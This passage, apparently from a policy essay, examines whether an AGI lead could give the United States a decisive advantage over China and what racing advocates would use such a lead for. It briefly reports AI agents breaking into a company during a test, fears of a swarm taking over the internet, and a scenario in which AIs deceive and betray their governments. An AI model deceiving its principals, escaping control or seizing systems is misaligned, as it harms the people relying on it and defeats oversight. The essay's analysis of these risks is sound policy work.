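| **99.9%** | 99% | 95% | 82% |

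Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each target, an attacker facing 200 targets has almost one chance in five of missing at least one, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In a real attack the failures would not be independent, since one flaw in a shared sensor network could spare many targets. The attacker also could not know its true odds because, as Fearon stresses, it would have to carry out thousands of steps it had never been able to test against the real forces.

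### Missile defence

If a first strike left only a few missiles, the attacker's defences might stop those. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's launch of 300 missiles at Israel, 99% of which the defenders intercepted, and imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But a 99% interception rate would still let three of 300 missiles through, and if they carried nuclear warheads they could destroy three cities.

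Pimpale argues that the real obstacle to missile defense has always been cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the leader's interceptors might cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The rival would then spend more on each missile it added than the leader spent to stop it.

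Pimpale's example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to reach on his own evidence. Research and overheads make up between half and 70% of spending at two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. If AI reduced both to nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, it would also have to remove 70 to 80% of the cost of production. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. His calculation also leaves out decoys, which cost the rival much less than a missile.

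A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle in small nuclear devices, since smugglers already get large amounts of drugs past border guards. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there.

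The leader may not need to be able to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether destroying most of it would be useful. Some argue that destroying 90% is pointless if the other 10% can devastate your country. Others argue that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit the damage could make more credible threats. Winter-Levy describes this second view as long-standing American policy. AI might well give a leader this kind of advantage, and it would matter in a crisis over Taiwan. But a government that expects to lose two cities if its rival defies its threats is still far from dominating the world.

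### Command systems and new weapons

Cyber operations could be the quickest route, since the attacker has almost nothing to build. The attacker would disable the networks the rival uses to detect an attack and order retaliation, rather than find the rival's weapons. A highly capable AI might find flaws in those networks that no human had noticed. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of a warning system but could confuse it or delay a response.

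A delay helps the attacker little unless it destroys the weapons before the delay ends. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some states bury command bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if a strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Attackers can't test their software on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a war. Fearon expects governments to respond to better hacking by disconnecting more of their systems from outside networks and using printed code tables.

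Weapons that nobody has invented are harder to judge. Aschenbrenner imagines drones the size of mice that sabotage missiles, swarms that threaten every enemy leader, and engineered diseases. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Some of these might need little industry, but a drone fleet needs factories, trained crews and new military procedures, and thousands of people with conflicting interests have to agree on the details. Fearon expects a delay between idea and use in almost every case. He also guesses that better targeting would help defenders more than invaders, who have to cross open ground.

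Fearon's broader objection is that if AI may do anything the laws of physics allow, people can imagine endless threats and no policy can answer them. He proposes some limits on what AI could do. For example, no AI could predict a general's plan of attack if the general chose it by flipping a coin in private. But he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His objection is a good reason not to base a strategy on unknown weapons, but it does not show that they are impossible.

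### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also dominate without attacking anyone, by growing until the rest of the world's economy hardly matters. Forethought, a research organisation, explores this possibility in an essay it calls speculative. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in more workers, who produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The essay models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the initial size of the economy and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

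Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that starts twice as large as its rival stays twice as large. Under Forethought's equation, the leader is 11 times as large as its rival by the time it has grown tenfold, and 101 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Forethought thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to pull so far ahead, and that with mature technology output might double in weeks. Forethought also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

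Aschenbrenner expects economic growth of tens of percent a year and a crushing economic lead within a decade. If two countries started at the same size and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. But that growth requires robots, factories, mines and power stations, which China is very good at building.

Trade makes the task harder, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to win by outgrowing the others. Britain multiplied its share eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and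 its allies together already produce more than half.

Forethought is more worried about copying. Others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer the technology that the leader has to invent. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build robots, which would help Germany's economy grow. To stop this, Washington would have to block profitable sales to friendly countries. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort of this kind. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to hold back authoritarian states.

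A comment on the LessWrong forum about *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that rivals could not keep up through spying, leaks and copying, because these happen at human speed. If the leader's economy developed 100 times faster than normal, its secrets would not leak 100 times faster, so its rivals would fall further behind. This is a good argument if growth becomes that fast, but if growth is only a few times faster, rivals would still have plenty of time to copy.

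Even complete economic success would leave China able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and they still cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. A country with 99% of world output could dominate China only if it used that wealth to remove China's ability to retaliate. In practice, this would again require satellites and interceptors, though a country that rich could afford far more of them.

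### How large the lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any state could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability, where a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 might require level 30. A superintelligence might overwhelm a country with today's AI but not a country whose AI was nearly as good. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it, including a rival just one level down.

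They give several reasons to doubt that the leader could open such a gap. Each advance at the frontier may need more computing power than the last, while followers can copy or steal the leader's models. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means secure against the best-funded state hackers. A state that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

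The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone reacted. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly claims that a large enough explosion would effectively give the first project a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly checked it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that such speed makes loss of control more likely, in which case no state would have the advantage. That weakens the case for racing, but it does not show that the gap would be small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their other points are inconclusive too, since AI could, for example, help companies improve their security enough to stop theft.

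The two researchers then present their conclusion as a payoff table. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Because a decisive advantage now looks less likely, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Their case against racing depends on their further claims that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation has its own benefits.

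Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. He and Lalwani think that deterrence will probably survive, but that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before the other side has built its decoys or moved its submarines. The leader would also be slow to use such a window, because armed forces take time to test and adopt new systems. The evidence seems to best support the view that a decisive advantage is unlikely if AI progress takes years, but possible if it takes months and the leader can use its advantage before others respond.

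### The dilemma

If the advantage is not decisive, the United States will have to coexist with a China that still has its nuclear weapons and is catching up in AI. Better weapons, a richer economy and a stronger negotiating position would all be worth having, but the United States could not use them to make China stop developing AI if China were willing to risk nuclear war over it.

If the advantage is decisive, or the rival thinks it will be, the rival has a reason to attack early, as Katzke and Futerman describe. That reason grows stronger as the leader seems to get closer to success, because the rival has less to lose by attacking. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, so fear of a first strike could provoke a war even if the strike were impossible. Most routes to a decisive advantage would also give plenty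 of warning, since other countries can watch a state launch thousands of satellites and build interceptors for a decade. The exceptions are hacking and the use of AI to analyse intelligence that a state already collects. Because a rival might never notice these, a lack of evidence would do little to reassure it. It might put its forces on higher alert or let junior officers launch missiles, which makes an accidental war more likely.

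## What advocates of racing say the lead is for

Whether or not its lead is decisive, the United States will have to choose what to do with it while China is catching up or fears that it never will. Advocates of racing vary widely in how much detail they give about this. They can be compared on four questions: what the United States would use the lead for, how long the lead must last, what China will do in the meantime, and what end state, or lasting arrangement between the powers, the strategy aims to bring about.

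The Trump administration set out the official position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in remarks by the president and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by American Global Strategies, an advisory firm that draws on former national security officials, builds on the Action Plan. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a strategy for the democracies. *2028* (2026), published by his company, Anthropic, compares two possible outcomes of the contest with China. Amodei then called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner explains what he thinks the lead is for in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

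| | Use of the lead | Length of the lead | China's response | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trump administration** | Set standards, gain wealth and military power, negotiate from strength | No figure | Talks, because it is behind | None given |
| **American Global Strategies** | Get the world to adopt American AI | No figure; the race is "a marathon" | Exports its own cheap AI | Free countries share a trusted AI system; no settlement with China |
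| **Anthropic** | Set norms, deter attack, gain leverage | 12 to 24 months, and growing | Falls behind, may cooperate on some issues | An international order led by democracies |
| **Amodei, 2026** | Make room for safety work | A year or two of extra time | May join a global slowdown | Progress slow enough for safety to keep up |
| ***Machines of Loving Grace*** | Military superiority, and benefits to share with partners | Possibly temporary | Becomes isolated, then gives up competing | Democracies keep the upper hand |
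| ***Situational Awareness*** | Make room for safety work, then offer a deal | About two years | Races, steals, may attack, then accepts the deal | A nonproliferation regime |

The administration and American Global Strategies call for winning the race but don't say what should come after. Anthropic's paper and Amodei's 2026 essay sketch what might follow, while *Machines of Loving Grace* and Aschenbrenner's chapter set out a sequence of steps ending in a settlement.

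### Statements that stop at winning

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a social media post attacking opponents of AI and data centres. He added, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026), that America was ahead of China and would stay there, and that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. Six days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He said nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI, and indicated that the large American defence budget would not help. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* presented his remarks as a response to Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

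A slogan or a remark at a political event can't be expected to set out a strategy. Bessent described only a Chinese victory, but if falling far behind in AI would make the American defence budget useless, it would make China's useless too, and the Chinese government can infer this from his remark.

Bessent had come closer to naming a use for the lead in May, while Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing. Avcioglu (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the US and China would agree on a protocol of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. He said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted they would be happening if China were as far ahead.

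Bessent may be right, but the talks don't prove it. Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful models, so both have a reason to talk regardless of who is ahead. The best-known precedent is also evidence against his view, because the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969, when the Soviets had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. Even if Bessent is right, he has explained only how to get China to talk, not what Washington would want from it beyond the protocol.

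The AI Action Plan gives a more general reason to lead, claiming that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. American Global Strategies, which quotes this claim twice, wants American chips, cloud services and models to be so good and so cheap that governments and companies everywhere choose them over Chinese ones. To achieve this, it recommends light regulation, faster permits for power plants and data centres, more visas for skilled workers, and a pause of five to ten years on conflicting state AI laws.

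The firm has little interest in holding China back. It thinks that attempts to slow China will probably backfire, and that export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful. It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market, so China would be a customer as well as a rival. It warns that within a few years Beijing could offer developing countries a complete package of chips and models that ties them to Chinese standards.

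Gwern's question mostly doesn't apply to this version of the race. A company that sells AI abroad earns money from the first sale, and the country gains influence as sales grow, so the lead is useful without anyone having to do anything special with it later. If AI spreads the way electricity and computers did, that may be all the strategy the US needs. But American Global Strategies also writes that AI could quickly eclipse nuclear weapons in importance, and that leading in AI is critical to deterring and winning wars. Market share is a poor answer to that kind of danger, because the use of American software in Brazil and Indonesia would not reassure Beijing if AI threatened China's nuclear forces.

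### A lead that the democracies hold

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, the day of Bessent's interview. It describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the good version, Washington has tightened chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and sped up the use of AI in democratic countries. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. If an American company makes another jump like Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

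Anthropic sees several uses for that lead. It would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. Their security staff could use the better models to repair their networks and make it harder for Chinese hackers to stay inside them. The lead would also deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic also expects the lead to reinforce itself, because the country with the best AI attracts allies, customers and scientists, who help it stay ahead.

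A government can learn more from all this than from "whoever wins, wins", but it is still a sketch. Anthropic writes that a lead is needed to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but doesn't name any terms. China also does surprisingly little in the good scenario. The state gives its chipmakers more money but they stay behind, its smugglers face better enforcement, and its AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies. China does not sabotage a data centre, threaten Taiwan or propose a deal of its own. A strategy that depends on deterrence and leverage needs to consider such moves, since deterrence and leverage are meant to deal with them.

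In the bad scenario for 2028, which looks much like 2026, Chinese models are a few months behind, China puts AI to use faster than the democracies do, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the developing world. Based on the gaps that Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI measured in 2026, the United States would have to roughly triple its lead to reach the middle of Anthropic's range. The November rule on rented chips is one of the measures Anthropic asked for. If it delays China's growth in computing power by about five months, and all of that delay carries over to Chinese models, a gap of four to eight months becomes nine to thirteen, which barely reaches the bottom of the range.

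Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest. On that view, step three of Gwern's list has no single starting point. But this leaves open how long the lead must last, since "12 to 24 months" describes only how far ahead the United States would be. A country can stay a year ahead for one year or for thirty. If the contest has no end, the United States has no date at which it could stop restricting China, and China has no reason to expect that the restrictions will ever end.

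*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's writing on China to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since the Chinese companies it wants to restrict compete with it. Its confidence about chips also deserves some doubt. It sees little evidence that China's chip industry will challenge American leadership, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chan's figures show that Chinese chipmakers are taking a growing share of their home market, which makes it less safe to assume that the gap will keep widening.

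### A coalition and its bargain

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had already described how the rivalry might end. A coalition of democracies, which he calls an entente, would gain an advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing circle of countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. The remaining adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer and giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

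Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence* calls answers to the question "What are we striving for?" "shockingly under-developed", but counts Amodei's essay among the most sophisticated and concrete so far. The bargain he proposes gives China a reason to accept it, which neither the administration nor American Global Strategies offers.

But the bargain takes time, and Amodei admits that the advantage may not last. Governments would have to agree on terms, and partners would have to get enough of the benefits to stay loyal, before isolation hurt China much. If China expects to catch up within a year, it can wait. It would also be hard to isolate while developers around the world download its models for free. The West's advantage over Russia after 1991 also wasn't permanent. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, recovered, and seized Crimea in 2014.

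Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejected the strategy in 2024. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but the race to AGI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes. If the West pursues the entente, he expects China to race too and both to neglect safety, so AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He doesn't believe companies that hint at a secret plan for control. Even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control, so it would have strong reason to publish a plan that worked.

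Tegmark proposes that countries build only "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and a company that wanted to build AGI would first have to show in numbers that the system was safe. He thinks the United States and China would each set such standards out of self-interest, since neither government wants a machine to overthrow it. The two could then press other countries to follow.

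The usual reply to critics of racing, such as Tegmark, is that a government cannot count on its rival's restraint. Tegmark can answer that leaders who understood the danger would stop without waiting for the other side. But those leaders would have to agree with him that control will probably fail, and people who study the problem disagree about this. Some think existing methods could be developed into a workable plan. Tegmark objects that none of the plans comes with a proof or a calculated limit on the risk.

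Another reply explains why people who share a fear of dictatorship can still disagree about racing. AI can only make a dictatorship permanent if the dictator controls the AI, so

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(people keep control) × P(permanent dictatorship, if people keep control).

Suppose two people both think that, if people keep control of AI, there is a 50% chance of permanent dictatorship. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that people will keep control, so she puts the overall chance of dictatorship at 40% and the chance of losing control at 20%. The second thinks there is only a 10% chance of keeping control, so he puts dictatorship at 5% and losing control at 90%. Because they disagree about control, the first will care most about who wins the race, while the second will want nobody to finish it.

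Tegmark's proposal also has gaps. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control, which leaves open which systems qualify, and a general-purpose assistant is much harder to judge than a program that predicts protein shapes. A government could also hold commercial products to strict standards while secretly building AGI for its army. As chips and algorithms improve, AGI would need less computing power, so governments that began by inspecting large data centres might have to police home computers within a decade or so, which is sooner than the end of the couple of decades Tegmark thinks humanity could still wait for AGI.

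If Tegmark is right about control, the AI would decide what to do with the lead. Otherwise, the coalition still has to explain how a temporary advantage produces a permanent settlement.

### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use up part of its lead. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, with robot soldiers and police who never disobey and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty. He says that he doesn't know which values are right and trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes. His plan has four steps:

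1. The United States secures its AI laboratories against theft, builds its data centres at home rather than in friendly dictatorships, and enters the intelligence explosion with a lead of about two years.
2. It spends some of this lead on safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving much of its computing power to safety research.
3. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it offers China a deal: America will not interfere in China's affairs and will share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.
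4. In return, China and other adversaries accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, which American military power ultimately enforces, as it does for nuclear weapons.

He rejects an earlier treaty because breaking it would be too tempting. In his view, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building more. With AI, a few months of secret work might give a country that cheated a decisive advantage.

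Aschenbrenner answers all four questions, which makes his plan unusually easy to test, and its first number, a two-year lead, already looks wrong. He wrote in 2024 that a two-year lead would leave room for caution and a two-month lead would leave none. The lead measured in 2026 was four to eight months, so a six-month pause would put the United States somewhere between two months ahead of China and two months behind.

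The timing of the offer is another weak point. Aschenbrenner wants the US to make it when China knows it has lost and so has no better option. But he also predicts that a state about to lose will have "tremendous" incentives to strike first. The best moment for the offer is therefore close to the most dangerous one. An earlier offer would be safer, but China might still hope to win and turn it down. He seems aware of the problem, since one of his reasons for making the offer is the risk of last-ditch sabotage.

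The end state is also hard to reconcile with his reason for racing. If the United States promises not to interfere in China and shares the benefits of superintelligence, the Communist Party stays in power and gets better technology, much of which it could use to watch its own people. The deal might protect Americans from a Chinese dictatorship but would do little for people living under one. Amodei's entente avoids this problem by tying the benefits to the promotion of democracy, but that gives the Party much more reason to refuse.

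In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, having companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify each other's compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

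Amodei recalls that he used to ask supporters of a pause, "what would you do with the extra time?" Gwern asks supporters of a race much the same question. In 2023, Amodei thought the pause supporters had no good answer, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

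Anthropic's CEO still wants to keep China behind. He called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" for the world and argued for continued limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment (KNBA, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also accepts that the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

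If China keeps up its old pace, any American slowdown that lasts until China catches up adds an amount of time equal to the lead. Suppose China is *L* months behind and American progress slows to a fraction *r* of its former speed. China then catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, in which the Americans make progress that would previously have taken six months. They gain six extra months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped completely and waited for China to catch up.

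The United States therefore can't get Amodei's year or two on its own with a lead of four to eight months. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too. This calculation may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies rely on distilling American models, as Anthropic claims, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy and slow them down too.

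Amodei also answers the objection that seeking a lead makes the race worse. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that if the two countries were neck and neck, the economic and military value of continuing would be too great for either to hold back. A lead would give one of them some room to stop and think. This is plausible for the country in front, but the one behind would have more reason to hurry. A national lead also wouldn't end the race between companies within the country. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, several American companies share the frontier, and each could still fear the others. Amodei's second step addresses that problem, though he concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

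Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the case for a lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it should last, and how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter. Amodei's proposal to slow down partly answers the last question, because he no longer takes control for granted.

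### Reasons to leave the plan unstated

Advocates who say nothing about the aftermath may have good reasons. The simplest, which Bessent's September remark suggests, is the defensive argument that the United States only wants to avoid losing. A country can justify building an air force to protect itself from conquest without knowing what it would do if it conquered others or how it would want the world ordered.

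This defence is respectable, but it commits those who use it to more than they may expect. If the only aim is to avoid a Chinese victory, racing alone and winning is worth no more than an arrangement in which neither side races. Those payoffs make the race a stag hunt, so the United States should be ready to stop if it can be confident that China has stopped too. It should also be content with equality. Most advocates want more than equality, so they have to explain what the extra lead is for. Anthropic asks for a "commanding lead" and regards a neck-and-neck race as dangerous in itself, and American Global Strategies praises the Action Plan's "bold vision of global AI dominance".

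A second defence is that AI changes so fast that a strategy written today may be useless by the time anyone needs it. The texts support this. Within two years Amodei went from urging the democracies to scale quickly to urging them to slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and he based his plan on a lead that the United States does not have.

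Yet the parts that went out of date were mostly numbers. A government can state its aims and make the details conditional, for example by deciding what it would offer China with a lead of two years and what with a lead of six months. In his 1947 argument for containing the Soviet Union, George Kennan named the outcome he hoped for, the break-up or mellowing of Soviet power. That gave American policy a recognisable aim for four decades, even as weapons changed enormously. Writing a plan down also makes its failures visible. Anyone can now see that Aschenbrenner's two-year lead has not appeared and ask what should replace it.

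Waiting to plan also has drawbacks. If the lead lasts only months, a government that starts planning when it gets AGI will spend much of the lead on planning. Officials are already deciding which chips China may buy and which foreign data centres it may rent from, and each decision makes some end states easier to reach and others harder.

The most serious defence of not publishing a plan is that doing so might frighten China. Amodei's September essay is a small test of this, because it set out his views on China at length and Beijing responded within days. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for containing China, KNBA reported. China Daily, also state-run, described it as an attempt to blunt China's progress and compared the coordination among American companies to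 a club that writes its rules before it draws up the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, made a related point in a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He cited a study which found that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders.

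State newspapers would probably have criticised almost any American proposal, and China Daily also called for cooperation where neither country can manage the risks alone. Even so, the reactions suggest that talking openly about keeping China behind does some harm, though they do not show that staying silent would do less. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly in reply to American charges about distillation, so Beijing was judging American aims by more than one essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, whom KNBA also quotes, thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington restricts China's access to computing power at the same time.

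US officials have said loudly that the winner takes everything, but they have said very little about what the winner would refrain from doing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, which first appeared in Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. The criticism applies more strongly to the officials' winner-takes-all slogans. A government that intends to use its lead with restraint loses little by saying so, although China may not believe it. Secrecy helps mainly when the plan is threatening, and in that case China has good reason to suspect it anyway and to send spies to find out.

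A secret strategy for the period after AGI cannot reassure China or help allies prepare, and voters cannot judge whether it justifies the race. Washington may have such a strategy. The lack of a public one is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because governments have sound reasons to keep some plans secret, including their military targets and the terms they would accept in a negotiation.

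## The uses a leader could make of its advantage

Even if Washington has a secret plan, it could use a lead in only a few ways. It could stop China's AI programme by sabotage, coercion or force. It could deny China chips and knowledge so that it never catches up. It could trade part of its advantage for limits that both sides can check, or use the lead to develop AI more slowly and safely. Or it could let China catch up and use the time to grow richer and better defended. Each candidate Gwern considered for his missing third step falls under one of these five uses.

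Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argued in 2025 that being first isn't enough, because what China builds second can still hurt the United States. If China built an AI that could disrupt the command system for American nuclear weapons in a small share of attempts, the United States would be in danger even if American AI could do the same to China more reliably. Adler concludes that Washington may need both containment (China never reaches certain capabilities) and verification (Washington can confirm that China has stopped trying), the same assurances China wants from the United States.

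Adler warns that few people have studied how to confirm that a country is not building AGI, and that China might yield only to a truly dominant lead. One of his readers could not think of any reason China would yield. "Contain and verify" is therefore a hard standard to meet, and only one of the five uses, the trade, is meant to do both.

### Five plans and the leads they need

The most detailed plans for using a lead come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with superintelligent AI either killing everyone or giving a small group permanent power. In July 2026 the group published its recommendation for avoiding this, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized as advice to slow everything down. In the group's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have if the American and Chinese governments had not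 acted.

The project compares five plans. The table uses the names that the blogger thezvi lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The figure for Plan B comes from Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the project that still called Plan B "burn the lead". The figure for Plan C comes from *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the project's draft advice to AI companies.

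| Plan | What happens | The lead |
|---|---|---|
| **S: Shut It All Down** | Countries stop developing more advanced AI | Nobody uses it |
| **A: Coordinated Slowdown** | The US and China slow down together and inspect each other | The US lets it shrink |
| **B: Fight China** | The US sabotages Chinese projects to gain time for safety work | At least a year |
| **C: Burn the Lead** | The leading company pauses for safety work before others catch up | One to 12 months |
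| **D: Race to superintelligence** | Companies race, and only a few employees work on the dangers | Nobody saves any of it for safety |

The lead of four to eight months measured in 2026 is too short for Plan B. It would be long enough for Plan C, but that plan depends on a company's lead over its nearest competitor, which may be an American company that is closer behind than any Chinese one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. David Matolcsi reports that the project gives Plans B and C together a 40% chance and Plan D a 30% chance.

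### Stopping the rival's programme

The most direct use of a lead is to keep others from catching up. In Plan B, the US government backs the American effort, cooperates with AI projects willing to work with it, and sabotages the others, above all the Chinese ones. It then uses the time this gains to have AI systems do safety research.

Sabotage gains less time than one might expect. If a country's computing power doubles every year, destroying half of it would set the country back by one year, and destroying 90% would set it back by about three years and four months. The real delays may be shorter, because a country that had just been attacked would probably rebuild faster than before, and its researchers would still know everything they had learned. It would probably also rebuild in places that are harder to reach. The attacker would have to keep attacking or frighten China into giving up.

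China would then have to accept a ban enforced by its main enemy, and it could refuse as long as it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Marsh sees no good way out of this kind of race. The United States could build a decisive advantage and impose its will on everyone, or it could hand control early to AI systems it does not fully trust, because they might win faster. China could see either move coming and escalate, perhaps as far as a world war. The two countries could also still make a deal, but in worse conditions than at the start.

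Matolcsi notes that the project's stories for Plans B and C both end in a war, broadly defined. In the Plan C story, the happier ending of *AI 2027*, an American AI tricks China into a false deal. China's own AI then betrays its government and installs a pro-American one without bloodshed. Matolcsi expects a real war to be more obvious than that.

An attacker also has to know what to attack and when. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) raises this difficulty for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A leader trying to stay in front has the same problem. It may be able to see that a data centre has stopped working, but not whether the work has moved elsewhere. Sabotage might therefore contain China for a while without letting the leader verify that China has stopped.

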